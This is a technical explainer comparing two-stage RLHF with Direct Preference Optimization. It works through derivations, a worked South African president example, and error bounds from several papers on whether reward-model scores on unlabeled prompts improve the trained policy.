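# Reward-model generalization to unlabeled prompts in two-stage RLHF

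## What each method can train on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. In the classic two-stage version, developers first use a set of human comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any prompt and response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with one classification loss and no separate reward model.

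A reward model can score responses to any prompt, including those with no human comparisons, so the second stage of RLHF can use many more prompts than the labeled set contains. Standard DPO can train only on the labeled prompts. This difference may be a built-in advantage of the two-stage method, but it isn't obvious what a model could learn about human preferences from prompts that have no human judgments.

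### Comparisons, rewards and policies

A prompt x is the text a user gives the model, and a response y is the text the model returns. A policy π is the language model treated as a rule that assigns probability π(y|x) to response y given prompt x. A preference dataset has n records, each with a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response a person preferred. The preferred response is y⁺ and the other is y⁻.

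*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes one such record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

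The usual link between labels and quality is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. DPO depends on the fact that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities. This also means that comparisons can't determine the reward's absolute level.

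Fitting a reward model means choosing the function r under which the observed labels are most probable, or equivalently minimizing

L_R(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) )

In practice, developers replace a pretrained language model's output layer with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues give the simplest version, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is the network's internal summary of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and η is a list of weights. Training is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two summaries. The reward model can be informative on a new prompt because the same η applies to every prompt, so a label on the South African question also shifts the scores of answers about Kenya.

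The second stage trains the policy to maximize

E over x∼ρ of [ E over y∼π(·|x) of r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, usually one already fine-tuned on example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues note that this penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. The formula contains prompts, responses and scores, but no labels.

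The objective has an exact solution, one prompt at a time:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. π⋆ maximizes the objective because the bracket equals β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π⋆ ), where the first term does not depend on π and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π⋆. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the second stage approximates the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps toward those that scored well.

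DPO starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap, and the gap is all that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. Putting the policy's log ratios where the rewards were turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy:

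L_DPO(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( β log( π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) ) − β log( π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ) ) )

Every policy trained this way defines an implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), for any prompt x and response y.

### One comparison through both pipelines

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the two answers about South Africa are the only ones possible, the reference policy gives "Zuma" a 60% probability and "Ramaphosa" 40%, and β is 1.

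Two-stage RLHF uses the preference label only in the first stage, to train the reward model. An untrained reward model scores both answers equally, so it gives the observed label a probability of 50%. Training widens the gap between the scores. If the gap reaches 2, the probability rises to 88%. The second stage keeps only the prompt, samples new answers from the policy and scores them with the reward model. At the optimum, the policy's odds of answering "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, which raises the probability of "Ramaphosa" from 40% to 83%.

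DPO uses the same record directly in the policy loss. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss again corresponds to a coin flip. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a weight that shrinks as the implicit rewards agree more with the label. If training stops at an implicit gap of 2, the policy gives "Ramaphosa" 83%, and the two methods reach the same result on this pair.

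A prompt with no comparison attached, such as "Who is the president of Kenya?", contributes nothing to the reward-model loss, which needs two responses and a label. Two-stage RLHF can still use it in the second stage, as one more draw of x. The policy produces several answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy moves toward the better-scoring ones. DPO cannot train on this prompt because every term in its loss needs a y⁺ and a y⁻.

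A DPO training step on South Africa still changes the policy's answers about Kenya, perhaps for the better, because all prompts share one set of network weights. Both methods generalize beyond the labeled prompts. But in two-stage RLHF, the reward model also generalizes from the labels, and the policy can train against its scores on the new prompt. The DPO loss has no term that depends on how the policy answers that prompt.

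GPT-4's answer was more current, longer, and more cautious than the one it beat, so the reward model could have learned to reward any of these qualities from that single label. On the Kenyan question, a longer or more cautious answer may not be more current, and a reward model that learned to favor length would push the policy toward long answers with a wrong name in them.

### Three kinds of training data

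*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) calls the second stage RMB-PO (reward-model-based policy optimization) when it uses only the prompts in the preference dataset, and RMB-PO+ when it runs on a separate pool of m prompts without preference labels. Out-of-preference data is anything the policy trains on that isn't in the preference dataset, which covers both new responses to labeled prompts and responses to new prompts.

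| Method | Labeled pairs | New responses to labeled prompts | Responses to new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Train the policy | Unused | Unused |
| RMB-PO | Fit the reward model | Train the policy | Unused |
| RMB-PO+ | Fit the reward model | Unused in the policy step | Train the policy |

As Li and colleagues define it, RMB-PO+ replaces the labeled prompts in the policy step with unlabeled ones, though a developer could mix the two. They also point out that DPO's derivation, which combines the two training steps into one loss, works only if both steps use the same data distribution. That condition fails when the second step uses new responses or new prompts, so no single loss covers the whole procedure.

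Comparing DPO with RMB-PO+ changes at least two things at once because, as the table shows, RMB-PO+ gets fresh responses as well as fresh prompts. If RMB-PO+ wins, the new prompts may not be the reason. Comparing RMB-PO with RMB-PO+ isolates the effect of unlabeled prompts, but published work includes this comparison too rarely. Li and colleagues make a related distinction in theory, splitting a policy's shortfall into errors from the reward model, from sampling too few responses and from sampling too few prompts.

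Standard DPO has no source of labels for new prompts, but it can train on them if a reward model supplies the labels. For *WildReward* (2026), researchers sampled four responses from the policy for each of about 20,000 prompts, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as if a person had compared them. The resulting preferences are pseudo-labels, meaning that a model assigned them. Methodologically, this is two-stage RLHF with a different optimizer in the second stage.

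### The argument for unlabeled prompts

The case for using them runs as follows.

1. Unlabeled prompts are cheap compared with human comparisons.
2. The reward model scores the policy's responses to those prompts accurately enough.
3. The policy does not already generalize as well without training on them.
4. Therefore training on them improves the policy.

Human preference labels cost more than labels from AI models. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts one human label at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label at under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per human comparison, the low end of the range it gets by dividing an earlier dataset's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Its machine-made comparisons cost between one and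 two cents each, including generating the conversations and having a model judge them. The human labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cost less, between $0.10 and $0.70 per annotated pair, but fewer than 20 annotators produced only 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work took about nine months. Unlabeled prompts are cheap because people produce them whenever they use chatbots. Li and colleagues cite a public collection of one million prompts from real users with no preference labels, though sampling and scoring responses to such prompts still takes computing time.

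The reward model only has to get the score gaps between responses to the same prompt about right. Overrating every answer about Kenya by the same amount, for example, does no harm. But accuracy on randomly sampled responses is not enough, because training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. Adding prompts doesn't fix this, since a systematic error on one prompt will tend to recur on many others. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias, and the same worry applies to reward-model scores.

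I think it is harder to establish whether the policy lags behind the reward model on new prompts.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, observe that developers commonly build the policy and the reward model from the same initial network and train both on the same comparisons. It is unclear why the two would generalize differently. If they generalize equally well, the DPO policy already answers the Kenyan question about as well as the reward model could teach it to, and the extra prompts are redundant. They might differ because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a reward model would generalize better than a policy from the same labels.

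Swamy and colleagues also put the most basic objection to the whole idea. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, no amount of processing can add information about the source of some data. The scores in the second stage come from a reward model, and the reward model got its information about human preferences from the n labels and from the pretrained network it started as. Sampling a million responses to a million new prompts adds no human judgment. The prompts do carry information about what users ask, which can help the policy spend its training on the right questions, but they are silent on which answers people like. Any gain has to come from making better use of the labels already in hand. (Pseudo-labels from an outside judge, like those of Banerjee and colleagues, are a different case, because the judge brings in whatever it learned from its own training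 data.)

Swamy and colleagues improved a DPO-trained policy for summarizing Reddit posts without collecting more human data. They fitted a reward model to the same comparisons used to train the policy, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO again on the best- and worst-scoring ones. All the prompts came from the preference dataset, so the gain came from new responses, and the experiment did not test whether new prompts would help.

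The DPO paper had touched on the question two years earlier. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on Reddit summarization, giving only PPO additional unlabeled Reddit prompts, and then tested both policies on news articles. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time, at the sampling setting that worked best for both. The extra prompts were not enough to put PPO ahead, but we can't tell whether they helped it at all, because the two runs also used different training algorithms and the test articles resembled neither set of prompts.

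*Direct Preference Optimization* calls this evidence initial and leaves open whether a DPO policy could make similarly effective use of unlabeled prompts by labeling its own responses. If the policy's implicit reward is used as the score on a new prompt, and β and the reference policy stay the same, the formulas above give the exact solution π_ref · exp( log( π/π_ref ) ), which equals π. A DPO policy is therefore already optimal for its own implicit reward on every prompt, labeled or not. Self-labeling needs another step, such as converting the scores into hard win-or-lose labels, before an unlabeled prompt can change the policy.

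## Error bounds that separate labels from prompts

A policy trained with two-stage RLHF can fall short because the reward model learned the wrong preferences from its n labels or because the policy was trained on too few prompts. Unlabeled prompts mainly help with the second problem. Several theoretical papers separate the two problems in error bounds, which are proven upper limits on the error, and show which terms in those bounds shrink as the number of unlabeled prompts, m, grows.

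### A simple bound and its proof

Li and colleagues prove the simplest bound of this kind. They judge a policy by its average true reward,

J(π) = E over x∼ρ and y∼π(·|x) of r(x, y)

and ask how far the trained policy π̂ falls below π⋆, the policy with the highest J. They set β to 0, so π⋆ here is the plain reward maximizer. All rewards, true and learned, lie between 0 and 1.

A developer knows neither r nor the full prompt distribution ρ. The second stage therefore maximizes a stand-in, Ĵ(π), which is the policy's average learned reward r̂ over the training prompts. Three quantities measure how bad a stand-in this can be:

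- ε_r is the largest gap between r̂(x, y) and r(x, y) over all prompts and responses.
- ε_s is the largest gap between an average over all of ρ and the same average over the training prompts, for any policy and any reward function with values between 0 and 1.
- ε_a is the largest gap between a policy's expected reward on a prompt and an estimate of it from a finite set of responses, again for any policy and any reward function.

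By Proposition 1 in the paper, J(π⋆) − J(π̂) is at most 2ε_r + 2ε_s for RMB-PO. For a reward-model-free method, which has only the recorded responses, the bound is 2ε_r + 2ε_s + 2ε_a.

The proof goes from π⋆ to π̂ in five steps. Write J_r̂(π) for the policy's average learned reward over the whole of ρ.

1. J(π⋆) ≤ J_r̂(π⋆) + ε_r, because replacing the true reward with the learned one changes the average by at most ε_r.
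2. J_r̂(π⋆) ≤ Ĵ(π⋆) + ε_s, because replacing all prompts with the training prompts changes it by at most ε_s.
3. Ĵ(π⋆) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), because π̂ maximizes Ĵ.
4. Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J_r̂(π̂) + ε_s, going back from the training prompts to all prompts.
5. J_r̂(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + ε_r, going back from the learned reward to the true one.

Chaining the five lines gives J(π⋆) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε_r + 2ε_s. Step 4 uses the gap in the opposite direction from step 2, but ε_s bounds both because replacing a reward function r with 1 − r flips the sign of the gap.

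Step 3 of the chain fails for a reward-model-free method because the method maximizes a rougher approximation of Ĵ, which uses the recorded responses in place of the policy's full range of responses. Moving from Ĵ to this approximation adds an error of up to ε_a for π⋆, and moving back adds up to ε_a for π̂. RMB-PO avoids this error because it can sample as many fresh responses as the computing budget allows, and Li and colleagues treat its average over responses as exact.

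The paper gives no separate proof for RMB-PO+. The same five steps carry over with m unlabeled prompts in place of the n labeled ones, and the paper adds only that ε_s is "generally smaller" with more samples. ε_r does not change, because the labels are the same. If ε_r is 0.05 and a larger prompt pool cuts ε_s from 0.10 to 0.03, the bound drops from 0.30 to 0.16. Adding more unlabeled prompts cannot bring it below 0.10, which is the contribution from ε_r.

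### Where the simple bound fails

A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method is better. With bounds of 0.30 for RMB-PO and 0.16 for RMB-PO+, RMB-PO could still have the smaller true shortfall, such as 0.05 against 0.15. To rank the two, Li and colleagues would need either a lower bound for the weaker method or experiments, and they use simulations.

A more serious problem is that ε_s need not shrink as m grows. If prompts vary continuously, so that no prompt ever comes up twice, a reward function can equal 1 on every prompt outside the training set and 0 on every prompt inside it. Its average is then 1 over ρ and 0 over the training prompts. Because the definition of ε_s allows any reward function, including this one, ε_s equals 1 however large m is. The bound then exceeds 2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed 1.

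Prompts are strings of text, so the set of possible prompts is discrete, but this barely reduces ε_s. If users drew uniformly from a billion prompts, a million samples would cover at most 0.1% of them, and ε_s would be at least 0.999. Ten million samples would only reduce that lower bound to 0.99.

The proof needs less generality because it uses ε_s only for the learned reward and two policies, π⋆ and π̂. Since π⋆ doesn't depend on the training prompts, its sampling error for a fixed reward shrinks like 1/√m. But π̂ does depend on them, and a lookup table that gives the best-scoring answer to each training prompt and nonsense to every other prompt also maximizes Ĵ. No finite number of prompts would rule this policy out, so a useful bound has to limit how freely the policy can vary from one prompt to the next. Language models share weights across prompts, which restricts this variation, but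 then the value of extra prompts depends on how well the policy already generalizes without them, and that generalization is the doubtful premise in the argument for using them.

ε_a has the same defect. If a policy puts all its probability on a response that nobody recorded, and the reward function gives 1 to that response and 0 to the recorded ones, the estimate is off by 1. The extra 2ε_a is therefore weak evidence against DPO. It also belongs to a method that averages a learned reward over two recorded responses, whereas DPO's derivation starts from the exact optimum over all possible responses.

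The remaining term, ε_r, counts harmless errors, such as overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount, which cancel between steps 1 and 5. It is also a maximum, so one response with a very inaccurate score sets its value, even if the policy would never produce that response. Li and colleagues call their analysis "quite basic" because it measures every error by its worst case.

### Bounds with sample sizes in them

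Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace the worst cases with averages and keep the KL penalty. For a given policy, they compare the true objective with an estimate that a developer can compute. The true objective is the true reward minus the penalty, averaged over all prompts. The estimate uses the learned reward, m sampled prompts and K responses to each. Its penalty is calculated from the log ratio log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), clipped to lie between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses can't dominate the average.

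For a policy fixed in advance, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the two numbers differ by at most

(1 + 2βτ) · [ √( log(4/δ) / 2m ) + √( log(4/δ) / 2mK ) ] + C · √L + clipping error

The bracketed expression is the sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the mean of N independent values from an interval of width w is very likely to lie within about w/√N of its expected value. Here w is 1 + 2βτ, because the reward spans a width of 1 and the clipped penalty adds 2βτ. The term with m alone is the error from seeing only some of the prompts, and the term with mK is the error from seeing only some of the responses. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks the response error but not the prompt error.

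The reward-shift error is C · √L. L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, so √L is its typical error there. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how far the policy's prompts and responses lie from the training distribution. To derive this term, Tang and colleagues write the reward model's average error on the policy's output as a weighted average over the training distribution. The weight w(x, y) is the probability of the pair (x, y) under the policy divided by its probability in training. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the weighted average by √E[w²] · √L, where √E[w²] is C. When the two distributions match, every weight is 1, so C = 1.

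The number of unlabeled prompts doesn't appear in this term. More labels can reduce L, but a developer can't compute L, because it compares the learned reward with the true one and preference labels show only which response won.

C is at most the product of a prompt part and a policy part. For the prompt part, suppose coding questions make up 10% of the labeled prompts but 50% of user prompts. Coding questions then have weight 5, the rest have weight 0.56, and the prompt part is 1.7. If coding questions were only 1% of the labeled prompts, the prompt part would be 5.0. With no labeled coding questions, it would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

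Unlabeled prompts from real users let the policy train on the kinds of questions it will receive in use, including coding questions, which are scarce among the labeled prompts. But the reward model must still score the coding answers, and its scores may be less reliable there because it was trained on few such answers.

The policy part measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, which produced the labeled responses, on the prompt where it moved most. In the South African example, two-stage RLHF raised "Ramaphosa" from 40% to 83%, which gives a coefficient of 1.3. The coefficient can be much larger when a policy is trained hard on long responses. If the policy always gives an answer that the reference policy would give once in 10,000 tries, the coefficient is 100. A typical reward error of 0.1 then gives a bound of 10, which is too large to be informative on a scale from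 0 to 1.

Finally, clipping distorts the penalty, and adding prompts does not remove this error if τ is fixed. A larger sample allows looser clipping, however, because each extreme value shifts the average less.

### A worked example

The table uses β = 0.05, τ = 10, δ = 0.05 and K = 4, with a typical reward error √L of 0.1 and coverage of 2. The factor 1 + 2βτ is then 2. The table leaves out the clipping error.

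| Prompts m | Reward error | Coverage | Prompt term | Response term | Reward-shift term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.200 | 0.340 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.240 |

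Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the bound from about 0.34 to 0.24. Increasing it further to 1,000,000 lowers the bound by only another 0.04, because the reward-shift term keeps the bound from falling below 0.20.

The gain disappears if the policy drifts enough while training on the larger pool to raise coverage to 3. This takes little drift. Picking the highest-scoring of eight samples from the reference policy gives coverage of about 2.1, and picking the best of eighteen gives about 3.0, even when the prompts match the labeled ones perfectly. Developers often use a larger pool to train for longer, which can increase drift, though the extra prompts don't themselves force it.

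The last row keeps 1,000 prompts but halves the reward error, which gives almost the same result as using ten times as many prompts. If reward error falls as 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many labels. At a dollar or more per human comparison, adding unlabeled prompts is the cheaper way to get this improvement, but getting much below 0.20 requires more labels.

All of these totals bound measurement error. A total of 0.24 means that the policy's measured objective is probably within 0.24 of its true one, whether the policy is good or bad. The five-step argument from Proposition 1 shows that if the trained policy has the best measured objective, its true shortfall against a rival is at most the sum of the two policies' measurement errors. This guarantee also depends on the rival's coverage, so it weakens when the labeled data miss the best responses, even if the trained policy stays close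 to the data.

### The price of choosing the policy

The bound in the table assumes a policy fixed before the prompts are drawn. Training chooses the policy by its performance on those prompts, which is why the bound did not rule out the lookup table. Tang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that weakens as the data has more influence on the choice of policy. It compares a distribution P over policy weights, fixed before seeing the prompts, with the distribution Q that training produces. The new bound has the same form as the earlier one, except that KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ) replaces log(4/δ) in both sampling terms, and the coverage coefficient becomes an average over Q.

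The sampling error increases only a little when a developer uses the prompts to choose among a few models. If a developer has 20 saved checkpoints, all made without these prompts, and uses the prompts only to choose the best one, KL(Q‖P) is at most log 20, or about 3. With 1,000 prompts and the other settings unchanged, the sampling error rises from 0.14 to 0.19.

Training all the weights of a network can make KL(Q‖P) much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1,000. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is then 2.1, which is more than the whole range of the clipped objective, so the bound guarantees nothing. The error falls to 0.67 with 10,000 prompts and 0.07 with a million. Extra prompts therefore help much more here than the first table suggests, and a developer with only a few thousand labeled prompts would have good reason to look for others. The floor from reward shift remains,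 and a policy that has moved far from its starting point is likely to have a higher coverage coefficient too.

This is a better argument for unlabeled prompts than the one based on ε_s. The more freedom the policy has to fit the quirks of a small prompt set, the more unlabeled prompts matter. But these are upper bounds, and a network may generalize far better than its KL term implies.

### Dividing a budget

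If every response costs the same and a developer can afford a fixed number of them, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt. In the example, 4,000 responses give a sampling error of 0.14 when they are split across 1,000 prompts, with four responses each, and 0.09 when they are split across 4,000 prompts, with one each.

Processing a prompt and generating a response rarely take equal compute. A language model processes the prompt once and can reuse that work for each response. Tang and colleagues find that the best K is then the compute needed to process a prompt divided by the compute needed to generate one response, raised to the power 2/3, with a minimum of one. If processing the prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, as it might with a long document and a short summary, the best choice is four responses per prompt. For a short question with a long answer,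 it is again one.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible values. A refined version of the rule uses the variances, and calls for more responses per prompt when answers to the same prompt vary a lot in quality and average quality varies little between prompts. With equal costs and 16 times as much variance within prompts as between them, it gives K = 4.

The advice is about measuring an objective accurately, and training methods can have other requirements. For example, building pseudo-labeled pairs for DPO, as in *WildReward*, takes at least two responses per prompt. Unlabeled prompts also don't improve the reward model's fit or lower coverage. Tang and colleagues note that new labels improve the fit, and that they also lower coverage if people label responses like those the current policy gives. They don't give a formula for dividing money between prompts and labels.

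### Unlabeled data in related theory

Other analyses also find an error floor set by the labels. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies how to adjust electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's patients from moment to moment, a medical problem with the same imbalance of data. The device records neural signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every 120 seconds, so most records have no reward. The method fits a reward function to the labeled records, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and trains a policy on all the records.

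The bound on the policy's shortfall has four terms. One vanishes with enough training iterations, and another with a strict enough confidence level. The third shrinks like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of labeled and unlabeled records. The fourth is the reward function's error multiplied by a coverage factor. With unlimited unlabeled data, only this fourth term matters, and it typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labeled records.

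The comparison with language models is loose because the unlabeled records here contain actions and what happened next, which bare prompts do not. The algorithm learns from these records how a patient's brain responds to stimulation. Two of the findings are still useful for RLHF.

Zhu and colleagues' "semi-pessimistic" method fills in each missing reward with a cautious estimate from the low end of its confidence interval. The labeled data then need to cover only what the best policy would do, whereas plain estimates require data covering what any policy might do, because training steers the policy toward whatever the reward function overrates. In a toy navigation task on a 3×3 grid with 120 labeled records, the cautious version clearly beat the plain one when the labels came from a narrow, nearly optimal policy, and the two performed similarly when the labels came from more random behavior.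 Standard two-stage RLHF uses plain estimates, with the KL penalty as its safeguard.

The other finding is that unlabeled data can sometimes improve the reward estimate. Zhu and colleagues first fit a flexible model, a random forest, to the labeled rewards. They then fit a simpler model to the forest's predictions on the unlabeled records, and use the labeled records to correct for the forest's errors. With many unlabeled records, this gives a more precise estimate than fitting the simple model to the labels alone, provided that the forest explains enough of what the simple model misses. The gain comes from using more of the information in the labels. RMB-PO+ does not use its unlabeled prompts this way, because it freezes the reward model before the second stage begins.

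Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare two-stage RLHF with DPO using the same n prompts for both. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of d_P features. Ignoring constants and the KL penalty term itself, the shortfall is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. With the best choice of β, DPO's rate becomes √(d_P/n). Any statistical advantage for RLHF in this comparison comes from the reward function being simpler than the policy, and doesn't require unlabeled prompts. If the true reward doesn't fit the linear form, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove, while tuning β can reduce the corresponding error in DPO.

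Those rates assume that both methods solve their training problems exactly. For t steps of gradient training, Nika and colleagues add to each method's bound an optimization error that shrinks exponentially in t. They keep this error separate from the statistical terms, so the effect of stopping training early isn't mistaken for an effect of the labels or prompts.

The proof for RLHF also contains a prompt-sampling term of order √( log(6/δ) / n ), which the final statement absorbs into the larger reward term, √(d_R/n). With a separate pool of m unlabeled prompts, the n in the prompt term would become m. For 4,096 reward features, as in the smallest LLaMA model, and δ = 0.05, the reward term is about 29 times the prompt term, ignoring constants. Unlimited prompts would therefore lower the total by about 3%.

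That figure is probably too low. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the trained policy as if it had been fixed before seeing the prompts, so the bound omits a term for choosing the policy using those prompts. If that term were as large as the reward model's term when m = n, unlimited prompts would remove half of the total bound.

The proof also requires independent data for the two stages, so Nika and colleagues suggest splitting the preference dataset in two. With a separate pool of unlabeled prompts, the split is unnecessary and all n labels can go to the reward model, which lowers its error term by about 29% compared with training on half of them.

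Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the true reward is available for any response, so they need no reward model and prompts are the only limited data. The reward is a weighted sum of features φ(x, y) with weights θ⋆, and the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( θ·φ(x, y) ). The gradient of the training objective is then a matrix times (θ⋆ − θ), where the matrix measures how much the features vary among the policy's responses to the training prompts. If the features vary in every direction, the gradient is zero only at θ⋆. A finite number of prompts is then enough to recover the best policy exactly, and more prompts don't improve it.

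The number of prompts that guarantees this grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of features, because feature vectors of limited length can't vary much in every direction at once. For 4,096 features, it is more than eight trillion.

The main theorem therefore uses a weaker condition called feature coverage, which requires the part of any new prompt's features that the training prompts miss to shrink at least as fast as 1/m. The shortfall is then of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, and the rate doesn't depend on the number of features. The condition rules out the reward function that equals 1 only on unseen prompts by assuming that unseen prompts resemble seen ones. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the 1/√m rate. The analysis requires about m² steps of ordinary gradient ascent to match this rate, or about m⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent, which is 10¹⁶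 steps for m = 10,000 prompts. Practical training runs take far fewer steps, so these guarantees don't cover them.

In this model, if the learned reward has weights θ̂, the optimal policy for that reward at β = 1 has θ = θ̂. A developer could therefore copy the reward model's weights into the policy and skip the second stage and its prompts. Unlabeled prompts can improve the policy only where this shortcut fails, for example because the policy can't represent the reward model's optimum or because nobody can compute that optimum.

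## When unlabeled prompts can and cannot help

If a policy can exactly match the optimum of a learned reward, unlabeled prompts may add nothing. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solution, regardless of how many labels there are or which prompts they cover. DPO never uses unlabeled prompts, so two-stage RLHF can't gain anything from them under these conditions.

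### Why the two methods can agree

Reward modeling and DPO both fit scores to the comparisons with the same logistic loss. Reward modeling searches a class of reward functions, while DPO searches the implicit rewards of the policies in its policy class.

1. If the two classes contain the same functions, the loss has the same minimizer in both. The best reward model is therefore the implicit reward of the DPO policy.
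2. The second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for that reward model.
3. The best policy for a policy's own implicit reward is that same policy, so RLHF ends at the DPO policy.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The reward class and the policy class define the same set of reward functions.
- Both methods use the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry loss. (People's real preferences don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.)
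- Every optimization reaches its exact optimum.
- Each optimum is unique. If not, the theorem equates the two sets of optima.
- β is 1, which simplifies the algebra.

Swamy and colleagues first prove this without a reference policy, using a bonus for varied responses in place of the KL penalty. Their version with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the policies that minimize, over all possible policies, the DPO loss and the same loss without the reference policy. They need this assumption because they match the reward class to log π(y|x) alone. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, match it to the full implicit reward, β log( π/π_ref ), and get the equality without this assumption.

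Uniqueness is hard to satisfy with a finite dataset, because many reward functions can fit the labels equally well and differ everywhere else. The theorem then guarantees only that the two methods have the same set of solutions. Two training runs can still reach different solutions, which can differ most on prompts without labels.

The data-processing inequality applies even when the classes don't match. Let U be what people prefer, D the labeled data, r̂ the reward model and π̂ the final policy. Then

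I(U; π̂) ≤ I(U; r̂) ≤ I(U; D)

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. This treats the pretrained network as fixed and assumes that the unlabeled prompts contain no hints about U. Real prompts sometimes do, for example when a user complains about the previous answer, but standard two-stage RLHF has no step that would learn from the complaint.

The inequality doesn't limit how well training uses the information in the labels, which leaves room for a gain.

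### Training on DPO's own scores

Step 3 restates the earlier finding that a DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward on every prompt, labeled or not. To see how far this extends, call the trained policy π_D and freeze its implicit reward, β log( π_D/π_ref ). For any prompt, the second-stage objective becomes

E over y∼π of β log( π_D(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = −β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_D(·|x) )

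The reference policy cancels because the penalty is also an average of log ratios. The right-hand side is zero when π equals π_D and negative otherwise, regardless of the size or mix of the prompt pool. The result also holds for a limited policy class, because DPO found π_D inside that class. It holds even if DPO training went badly or stopped early.

Changing the penalty coefficient from β to β₂ does change the best unrestricted policy, which becomes proportional to π_ref · (π_D/π_ref)^(β/β₂). In the South African example, DPO raised the probability of "Ramaphosa" from 40% to 83%. Halving the penalty would make it 97%, and doubling the penalty would make it 64%. The new penalty strengthens or weakens the preferences DPO already learned, but it doesn't change the order of the implicit rewards.

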